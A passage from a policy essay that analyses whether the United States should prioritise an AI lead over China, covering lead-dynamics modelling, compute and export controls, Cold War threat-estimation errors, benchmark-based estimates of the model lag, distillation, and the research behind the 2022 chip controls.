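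*yearly change in the technology gap = φ + λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap*

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' technology. φ is a temporary head start, λ measures how the current gap affects its own growth, and β measures how much developers learn from wide use of AI. When λ is negative, copying shrinks the lead. With λ at −0.25 and nothing else at work, a leader that starts twice as good as its rival is about 1.4 times as good after just under three years. When λ is positive, the lead grows because the leader is already ahead. With λ at 0.1, a leader that starts twice as good is four times as good after about seven years. Further equations track how widely each side uses AI and how much hardware it can buy with its extra income.

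Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges and head starts of three to 24 months.

| Length of head start | Runs in which the gap closes | Runs that reach a 100-fold income gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

The lower and upper figures depend on how quickly investment responds to higher productivity. Only about 4 percent of the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap reached it without self-improvement. In those runs, the leader typically spent its extra income on hardware, which let it use more AI and earn still more.

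These percentages are shares of the sets of assumptions tested, not the odds of anything happening. They are useful for showing what the dispute depends on. A longer head start leads to an extreme outcome under more sets of assumptions but barely changes how often the follower catches up, which depends mostly on the strength of the feedback. Sytsma does not claim to know whether AI progress feeds on itself as strongly as the model assumes. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that nobody loses control of it. It gives some support to the idea that a lead of months could become permanent, but its extreme gaps take up to 20 years to develop, rather than months.

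Premise 3 is therefore conditional. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* sets out three yes-or-no questions: whether progress will accelerate towards superintelligence, whether breakthroughs will be hard to copy, and whether China is truly racing for the frontier. The possible answers give eight worlds, and the case for putting the lead first is strongest in the one where all three answers are yes.

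### What governments can change

The clearest support for premise 4 is in compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic gives much of the credit for China's shortage to export controls. Rhodium Group has projected how much difference the next round of American decisions could make:

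| American policy | US compute as a multiple of China's, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets Chinese firms rent American compute through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforces strict limits on chips, smuggling and remote access | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Washington's policy and Chinese chip production can evidently both change the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese production leaves the United States with the same fivefold advantage in 2030 as a lenient policy with slow growth. More compute doesn't guarantee better models, and whether chip controls preserve a lead in capability is a separate dispute.

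Ding wants the government to use other tools. In Senate testimony, Ding recommended support for community colleges and for centres that help small businesses adopt AI. Ding has also criticised the government for turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers. These measures fit premise 4 as well as chip controls do, although they work more slowly. Ding admits that it is also harder to win political support for them, because the benefits go to many scattered groups.

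### The missing premise

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a lead is valuable and that governments can get one. The lead may still be worth no more than what a country has to give up for it.

Amodei's position shows a gap in the argument, because he wants the United States to lead China but also wants a law that slows American companies down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, Amodei (2026) says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and supports export controls on China, but he also calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Someone who cared only about the lead would not volunteer for either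 wait. Amodei wants a lead partly so that the United States can give up some of it for safety.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if losing ground to China is worse than the dangers both countries share, such as an AI system that escapes human control. Most advocates leave this assumption unstated, but the investor Marc Andreessen states it in an essay that Transformer quotes: "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

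The comparison must consider how likely each outcome is as well as how harmful it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing cuts the chance of China taking the lead from 30 to 20 percent but raises the chance of a disaster for both countries from 2 to 5 percent. Racing is then worthwhile only if a Chinese lead would be more than three-tenths as bad as the disaster. Someone who fears the disaster more than a Chinese lead could still reasonably choose to race, but would need estimates of these probabilities and harms, which the four premises don't provide.

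A common argument is that China would race whatever the United States did. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes this as an argument against trying diplomacy first. If it is true, American restraint would give up the lead and add little safety. Graylin calls the claim "complete BS" and points out that Chinese regulators have checked 700 or 800 models before release. However, those checks cover political messaging as well as safety. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. China is willing to regulate chatbots, but that doesn't show that Beijing would slow its most advanced research.

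A better defence of the conclusion is that a large lead reduces the shared danger. Anthropic argues that companies in a close race will skip precautions and governments will hesitate to impose them, while a country that is well ahead has time to be careful. This works only if the leader uses the time that way. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, offers a different way to reconcile the two aims, which is to measure success by the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Good risk management is then itself a competitive advantage. But a country could win by that measure with the second-best models, and policy would no longer put the lead first in the sense that most hawks intend.

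The conflict between speed and control is sharpest in arguments that rely on recursive self-improvement. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and every other source of national power. The faster AI improves itself, the more a lead of months is worth, but the less time its makers have to find out whether they can control it.

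## How security analysts assess threats, applied to AI

The case for prioritizing a lead over China in AI depends on estimates of what China can do with AI and what it wants. Security analysts make these estimates with methods their predecessors developed in the Cold War to judge Soviet bombers and missiles from very little evidence.

### The working habits

Security analysts' most basic habit is to judge capabilities before intentions. A government can hide its plans or change them overnight, but it needs years to build a bomber fleet, so weapons look like the safer guide to the threat. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, writes that by mid-1946 American officials already agreed that Stalin believed conflict with the West was destined. With hostility assumed, much of the remaining work was to find out what Soviet forces could do. Analysts of AI who follow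 this habit count chips and data centres and compare test scores.

Worst-case planning means preparing for the most harmful thing a rival could plausibly do, even if it is unlikely. The reasoning is that a country with too few weapons may lose a war, which is worse than wasting money on too many. *How We Got Oversold on Overkill* (Cahn 1993) quotes Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary for most of the 1980s, defending the practice: "You can't afford to be wrong." Michael Kuiken applied the same rule to AI when he advised the US-China commission to assume that China could surprise the United States at any time.

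Net assessment compares both sides' strengths and weaknesses over time, including the effect of each side's forces on the other's. An American intelligence estimate of March 1956 covered only "gross" capabilities, meaning the attack that Soviet bombers could mount before American defences shot any of them down. It was meant as one input to a separate study of "net" capabilities. Chip counts and test scores are gross measures. If a Chinese model can find unknown flaws in software, a net assessment would also include how many of those flaws American companies have already fixed with their own models.

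In a war game, people play the governments in an invented crisis, and umpires decide what follows from each move. Games can expose options and misunderstandings that an analyst working alone would miss, but they are poor forecasts because the outcome depends on the rules and the players. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) describes an experimental game in which players who overrated their own chances were especially likely to attack without provocation, though the effect was statistically significant only for men. A game about AGI has the further weakness that its designers must decide beforehand what AGI can do, which is usually what is in dispute.

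Analysts also reason from historical analogy, and their favourite comparison for AI is nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues borrow a strategy, adapting mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on a rival's AI infrastructure deters any bid for dominance. Toby Ord draws a warning from the Manhattan Project. Because Soviet spies got through its security, he concludes that a leading AI laboratory couldn't count on secrecy to win it time for safety work at the end.

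Hatz acknowledges that critics have good reasons to doubt the nuclear comparison, because AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies develop most of it, and experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, since finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is itself informative. This is a fair defence of scholars who study the differences, but a weaker defence of a commission that proposes a new Manhattan Project without discussing them. Hatz also selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so the sample leans towards people who find the analogy helpful.

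Any of these methods can go wrong through mirror imaging, the error of assuming that a rival thinks as you do. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American spy agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded the warning was a sales pitch. Translation can add to the problem because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an American reader may read an ambition into a Chinese plan that its drafters never had. Doves make the same error if they assume that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI as much as doves do.

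### The bomber gap and the missile gap

At an air display in 1955, the Soviet air force appears to have flown the same ten Bison bombers past the reviewing stand more than once, in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, Western observers thought they had seen at least twenty, which at normal maintenance rates implied a fleet of up to forty. The March 1956 estimate predicted 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, a second type of heavy bomber, by mid-1959. The Soviet Union never built more than 100 Bisons, and it kept about 100 Bears in service as bombers.

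Mirror imaging contributed to the error. American analysts expected the Soviet air force to follow the American path from medium bombers to a mass-produced equivalent of the B-52, but Soviet leaders had little interest in heavy bombers and chose missiles. The 1956 estimate had listed this among the things that could prove it wrong. It stated that there was too little intelligence to predict the size of the bomber force with confidence, and that the forecast relied partly on how Soviet leaders "may assess their future requirements".

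In the missile gap debate that followed, the intelligence agencies disagreed widely in 1960 over how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would soon have ready to fire, as the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record. In September 1961, the estimate in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) sharply lowered the projections because of new intelligence, much of it from the first photographic satellites. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented.

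| Estimate | Missiles or launchers in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

A later estimate published by the U.S. State Department put the number of working launchers in October 1963 at 105 to 120. The September 1961 forecast, made once analysts had evidence to examine, was therefore about right.

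After the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile, analysts assumed it would build hundreds. But the missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders seem to have decided to build only a few while they developed a better one. The test showed that the Soviet Union could make the missile, but it was much weaker evidence of how many it would make. Similarly, a single impressive AI model is limited evidence of what a country will deploy at scale.

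### Team B

In the mid-1970s conservatives complained that the CIA was too relaxed about Soviet power. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts examine the agency's secret data and write competing estimates. Three groups did so, and the one that became famous as Team B, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims.

Team B rejected putting capabilities first. It argued that the CIA relied too heavily on "hard" technical data, neglected what Soviet leaders wanted and assumed they shared American ideas about nuclear war. That last complaint, about mirror imaging, was reasonable, but some of Team B's forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the actual number was 235. Cahn, an arms-control official under Carter and a critic of the exercise, also reports that when Team B found no evidence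 of a Soviet system for hunting submarines undetected, it took this as a sign that there might well be one, so no finding could have lowered that assessment.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* found that some of the criticisms were valid, especially on technical questions, but that the group on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. It did not try to decide whose estimates were correct. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of Team B's report, with an introduction arguing that American assessments of adversaries still suffer from some of the faults Team B identified, such as viewing each weapons programme in isolation.

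Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. An estimate that turns out far too high is not threat inflation if the analysts had thin evidence and admitted it. By that standard, the bomber forecast was mainly an honest mistake, at least until people repeated the numbers without the caveats. Team B's reasoning about the submarine-hunting system fits the definition much better.

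### Threats that analysts underrated

Analysts also miss real dangers, so a list of false alarms proves little. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one that August. In 1950 American leaders sent forces towards the Chinese border in Korea despite Beijing's warnings, and China sent in almost 800,000 troops. Kahneman and Renshon attribute this to a failure to see how threatening the advance looked from China. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, holds that the CIA tended to underestimate the growth of Soviet programmes in the 1970s and overestimated the threat in the 1980s. The underestimates give Team B's complaint some support. However, *Remembering Team B*, published by Militarist Monitor, a site critical of hawks, cites Cahn's finding that some figures Team B attacked as too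 low, notably on military spending, were already too high.

Analysts can overstate and understate a threat at the same time. History News Network describes a study of interviews with former Soviet officials, sponsored by Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's net assessment office for four decades. The study found that Americans had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness because they did not realise how far the defence industry, rather than the high command, was driving the build-up. They had also played down the chance that Moscow would strike first in a crisis. Foreign analysts could similarly misread China if they took data centres that a province built to boost local growth as a sign of Beijing's aggressiveness.

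### Research on bias

Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, and Renshon list seven common errors of judgment and argue that almost all of them make hawkish advice more persuasive than it should be. One is the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. In a classic experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when they knew the writers had been told which side to take, they assumed the essays largely reflected the writers' own views. People make this error selectively with a rival they distrust, attributing its hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to pressure from circumstances. An analyst with this bias would attribute a Chinese company's purchase of chips to ambition and its safety pledge to public relations.

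Another of the errors directly affects worst-case planning. When a danger depends on two uncertain steps, people tend to forget the first. Israeli hawks in the 1970s stressed how valuable the Sinai peninsula would be if Egypt attacked, and gave less thought to whether returning it would make an attack less likely. The chance of losing a war is the chance that war comes multiplied by the chance of losing it if it does. Similarly, the chance that China reaches AGI first and then dominates the world is the chance that it gets there first multiplied by the chance that it would dominate if it did.

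Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that the experiments did not involve international conflict and that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision. They also accept that suspicion is sometimes justified, as it was with Hitler.

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied real decisions using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how Britain viewed Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations viewed the Soviet Union. Leaders tended to judge an adversary's intentions from vivid information, such as their impressions from meeting its leaders. Intelligence services relied on the adversary's military inventory, which they had spent years learning to track. So analysts may infer aims from capabilities partly because their organisations know how to measure capabilities. Analysts may come to use compute this way when they assess AI. Yarhi-Milo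 did not test which group read intentions more accurately, so the study does not show that inferring aims from capabilities is a mistake.

Johnson and Tierney (2019), in *Bad World*, trace threat inflation to a general human tendency to give bad news more weight than good. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment with the American public, found the same pattern. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as a sign of hostility, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory.

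One defence of exaggerating threats is that a good warning system should sometimes produce false alarms. Johnson and Tierney reply that if officials were following this strategy, the archives would show them deliberately choosing to exaggerate, and there is little sign of that. Weinberger came close to describing such a choice, however, when he defended worst-case analysis and added "if it was overkill, so be it". A better objection is that false alarms between states can do harm, because a rival can see the response and build more weapons of its own.

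### DeepSeek's R1, read two ways

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. It nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had estimated that the computing for the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, cost about $5.6 million, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

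Opponents of export controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. The United States had restricted chip sales to China for more than two years, yet a Chinese company had nearly matched a leading American one, apparently on a small budget. Some thought the shortage of chips had even helped by forcing DeepSeek's engineers to be efficient.

Supporters of the controls drew the opposite lesson. Dario Amodei argued within days that R1 made the controls more important. The $5.6 million covered one training run and left out the earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had used the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2022 limits and that Washington restricted only a year later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

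David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, Transformer reports. Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 came out.

People arguing about DeepSeek's R1 model repeated all the assessment habits of the Cold War. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison was probably more awkward than he intended, because the rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was a version of the cumbersome missile behind the missile gap. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H100 chips, which it couldn't discuss because of the export controls. Chip smuggling was a real problem, so his suspicion was not absurd. But his explanation makes DeepSeek's silence count as evidence of hidden chips, which resembles Team B's argument about submarines.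 People who took $5.6 million as the whole cost of catching up made the opposite mistake by accepting the lowest figure available.

R1 should have lowered an analyst's confidence in the export controls only to the extent that such a model was more likely if the controls were failing than if they were working. Suppose an analyst had thought it equally likely that the controls were slowing China down substantially and that they were not. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a model as good as R1 had a 30 percent chance of appearing by January 2025 if the controls were working and a 60 percent chance if they were not. After R1, the analyst should put the chance that they were working at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or one in three. An analyst who thought the H800s made R1 just as likely either way should not have changed their estimate. R1 alone also couldn't settle whether controls that were not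 working should be dropped as futile or tightened because they leaked.

The best check is to ask what each side would have said if DeepSeek's R1 had been a bad model. Supporters of export controls could have said that the controls were working and should stay, and opponents could have said that China was too far behind to need controlling. If so, the release did not affect either recommendation, although both sides cited it as proof. Some evidence could have lowered the alarm, such as purchase records showing that DeepSeek had only chips bought legally before the rules changed, or a next model that fell further behind for lack of compute. Supporters of tighter controls would have been making a testable claim if they had named such results in advance, as would opponents if they had said how long the controls would have to delay China to count as a success.

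### Where AI breaks the habits

Analysts disproved the missile gap by photographing Soviet launch sites. The sites took about eighteen months or more to build, and the September 1961 estimate expressed confidence that analysts would notice a large construction programme. Satellites can also find big data centres and their power lines, but they can't show which model is running inside or how good it is. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone with the file can copy it to another computer in hours. Counting chips helps to estimate how much training a country can do, but it gives little warning of a better algorithm.

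The evidence about AI is in one respect much better than the evidence about Soviet weapons, because any researcher can download and examine R1, while no American pilot could test-fly a Bison. Analysts therefore know a great deal about the models that Chinese companies publish. They know far less about unpublished or military models, which makes it tempting to assume the worst about them, as Team B did with Soviet weapons. What analysts learn from published models also goes out of date quickly. The 1961 forecast held for two years, but R1 appeared only four months after the American model it resembled.

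Worst-case planning transfers least well to AI. Factories and runways limited how many bombers the Soviet Union could have, so even the gloomiest forecast had an upper limit. Nobody can set a similar limit for an AI that improves itself, so the worst case becomes permanent defeat, and almost any measure to avoid it seems justified. Yet by Weinberger's rule, the same government should also slow down, because losing control of the AI is a worst case too.

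## What it means to be ahead

Analysts measure the American lead over China by the time lag between comparable models, the difference in their scores on the same tests, the computing power installed in each country, and how widely firms and armies use AI. These measures can give very different results. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that it could narrow the gap with the United States to "weeks". Four days later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a British and American government test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

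### Time lag

The time lag is how long ago the best American model was about as good as the best Chinese model is now. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated the lag at about eight months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

To combine results from many different tests, CAISI borrowed item response theory from the psychology of exams. It treats each model as a student with a certain ability and each task as a question with a certain difficulty:

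*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and every additional 200 points of ability triples its odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

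On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only two months behind. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included two that were not public. CAISI does have a stake in the answer. When NIST, its parent agency, announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". But Epoch AI, a private research institute, gets a similar result with its own index. It found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

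More recent estimates are in the same range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), is the best open-weight model at hacking and performs as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

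All these estimates compare released models. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so the lag between laboratories could be longer or shorter than the lag between their products. The estimated lag also falls when a Chinese company releases a strong model, then grows by a day every day until the next one.

Converting points into months adds uncertainty. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. But it also found that the frontier had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes nearly seven months. Both findings can be right, because the frontier moves in jumps. Comparing open with closed models is also a rough stand-in for comparing China with the United States, since some Chinese models are closed.

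The measured gap also depends on which American model is used for comparison. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest model took 93 days to reach the level of one American system. The Moonshot model still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

### Test scores

A simpler method is to express the difference between the best American and Chinese scores as a percentage. By this measure the gap has almost closed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October.

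The size of the gap depends heavily on which tests go into it, as some of CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% |
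| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

Both models score close to full marks in mathematics, so that test can show little difference between them. An average made up mostly of such tests will show a small gap even if the models are far apart on harder work. The two tests that were not public, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, show some of the largest gaps.

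Percentages of an index also depend on where the scale starts. DeepSeek's 800 is 37 percent below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI had added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap between the same two models would have been 20 percent.

Developers can also pick the tests that suit them. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Yet Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, ranked Kimi K3 below both. The joint hacking test, published as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included a benchmark on which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and that result may be more useful to a security analyst than the 35 Moonshot published.

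### Computing power

Epoch AI can use customs records to estimate where the world's AI compute goes because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan before shipping them. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 percent of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (SunMedia, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, says the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the computing power because it relies on weaker chips.

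This is the most lopsided of the four measures. Bogaart and colleagues also report that the amount of compute the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If American purchases have grown at that rate, a ratio of seven to one means China is now adding compute at roughly the pace the United States did a little over two years ago. By that estimate, China is about two years behind in compute but seven or eight months behind in models. The lag in models is probably shorter partly because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and partly because a follower can learn from what the leader has already done.

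Customs records miss some chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* treats the difference as a sign of smuggling. Trade data also can't count chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China. A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, since a company in Shanghai can rent a data centre abroad.

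### Adoption

Adoption is the hardest of the four to measure. Analysts usually survey firms and report the share that say they use AI, which counts a firm where one clerk uses a chatbot the same as a factory that AI runs. For militaries, they mostly count contracts, which record purchases rather than use by units.

No 2026 figures comparing American and Chinese firms are as authoritative as Epoch AI's compute shares, and there is even less evidence on the two countries' armies. Ding's comparison of cloud computing used 2018 data, and the 70 percent figure in China's AI+ Initiative is a target.

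CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared adoption and found DeepSeek behind, but it compared products rather than countries. When an American firm runs a Chinese model, both American adoption and China's market share go up, and it is not obvious which country has gained. This is awkward for Ding, Chan and others who think adoption matters most, because adoption is the form of lead that analysts are least able to check.

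### What seven months is worth

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model by the length of task it can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. If a follower is on the same curve, its position is easy to work out:

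*follower's task length = leader's task length ÷ 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)*

With a lag of seven months, the divisor is 2^(7/3.6), or about 3.9, and 27 hours becomes about seven. Other published lags give very different results:

| Lag | Follower's tasks are shorter by a factor of | Follower's task length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's minimum) | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 3.9 | 7 hours |
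| 8 months (CAISI) | 4.7 | 5.8 hours |
| 14 months (Epoch AI's maximum) | 14.8 | 1.8 hours |

A seven-month lag is therefore a large gap in capability. After seven months the follower can do the 27-hour tasks, but by then the leader can do tasks of about 104 hours and is still 3.9 times ahead.

The ratio is more reliable than the hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would put the ratio between about 3.4 and 4.5. The hours could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to show that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so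 equal ratios at different points on the curve do not represent equal leads.

The value of a seven-month lead depends on how the leader uses it. A software company can use those months to fix flaws before attackers find them, but the fixes also have to reach users in time. Bogaart and colleagues describe an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3, working without human help on an isolated system, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security patches that developers had published but users had not yet received. GLM-5.3 succeeded even though it was more than half a year behind the best American models at hacking. This illustrates the absolute danger that Remler wants policymakers to measure.

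### Distillation

A developer that is behind can shorten its lag through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's outputs. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, saves its answers, including any working it shows, and trains the weaker model to produce the same answers. This saves much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like, which may otherwise take human experts or long trial and error. The developer still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train and run it.

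On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. The American complaint is more about permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

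Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. CAISI's results are consistent with heavy copying. A model trained on another's answers might well do better on familiar tests than on unpublished ones, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did. But the same pattern would appear if a developer had trained for the well-known tests or reported only its best results.

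The American crackdown on distillation could provide a better test. If Chinese models fall further behind once they lose access to American ones, copying probably accounted for much of their progress. But the gap is expected to grow to nine months, which Ahmed attributes partly to the crackdown and partly to export controls, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

A company that relied on distillation alone would always be somewhat behind, because it can't start copying a stronger model until it has access to it. The lead this gives the stronger model's developer is temporary, but long enough to help a software company that needs a few months to fix its flaws. Anyone who expects to stay permanently ahead by building AGI first would need the leader to stop giving outsiders access.

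Compute is much harder to copy. Even a perfect imitation of an American model needs chips to run on, and a country with seven times the computing power can run about seven times as many copies. American companies could also protect their best models from distillation by keeping them in-house, but they would lose customers, and the United States would give up some of its lead in adoption to protect its lead in models.

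## How research papers became chip export controls

Washington can act on compute more easily than on any other part of the American lead, and the export controls of 7 October 2022 were its boldest attempt to do so. Analysts had published a case for controls more than two years earlier, and several of them then went to work in the White House. Their research appears to have shaped the policy, but officials may simply have agreed with it. The research influenced the controls only if they would otherwise have been different, later or weaker.

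The main account of what happened is WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, which Graham Webster published in August 2025 after interviewing more than ten former officials and policy experts. A 2026 Carnegie Endowment history of Biden's China policy draws on 33 former officials and gives more detail on the arguments inside the government.

### The plan on paper

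The plan relied on a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that their governments can deny a rival access to it. Chip factories use light to print circuits on silicon, and very few companies can build the lithography machines that do this. In December 2019 CSET identified these machines as a key constraint on Chinese chipmaking.

In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) examined what would happen if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refused to sell China chipmaking equipment. Companies from those three countries had more than 90 percent of the world market for the equipment, and Chinese companies had about 2 percent. Without these sales, China could not build advanced chip factories, and those it had would close as their machines wore out. Chinese buyers would then have to import advanced chips from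 companies based in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments could block sales to China's army and surveillance agencies. Khan and Flynn estimated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3 percent to 0.2 percent.

They also wanted the allies to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use. Otherwise, Chinese customers would buy from Chinese factories and help fund their improvement.

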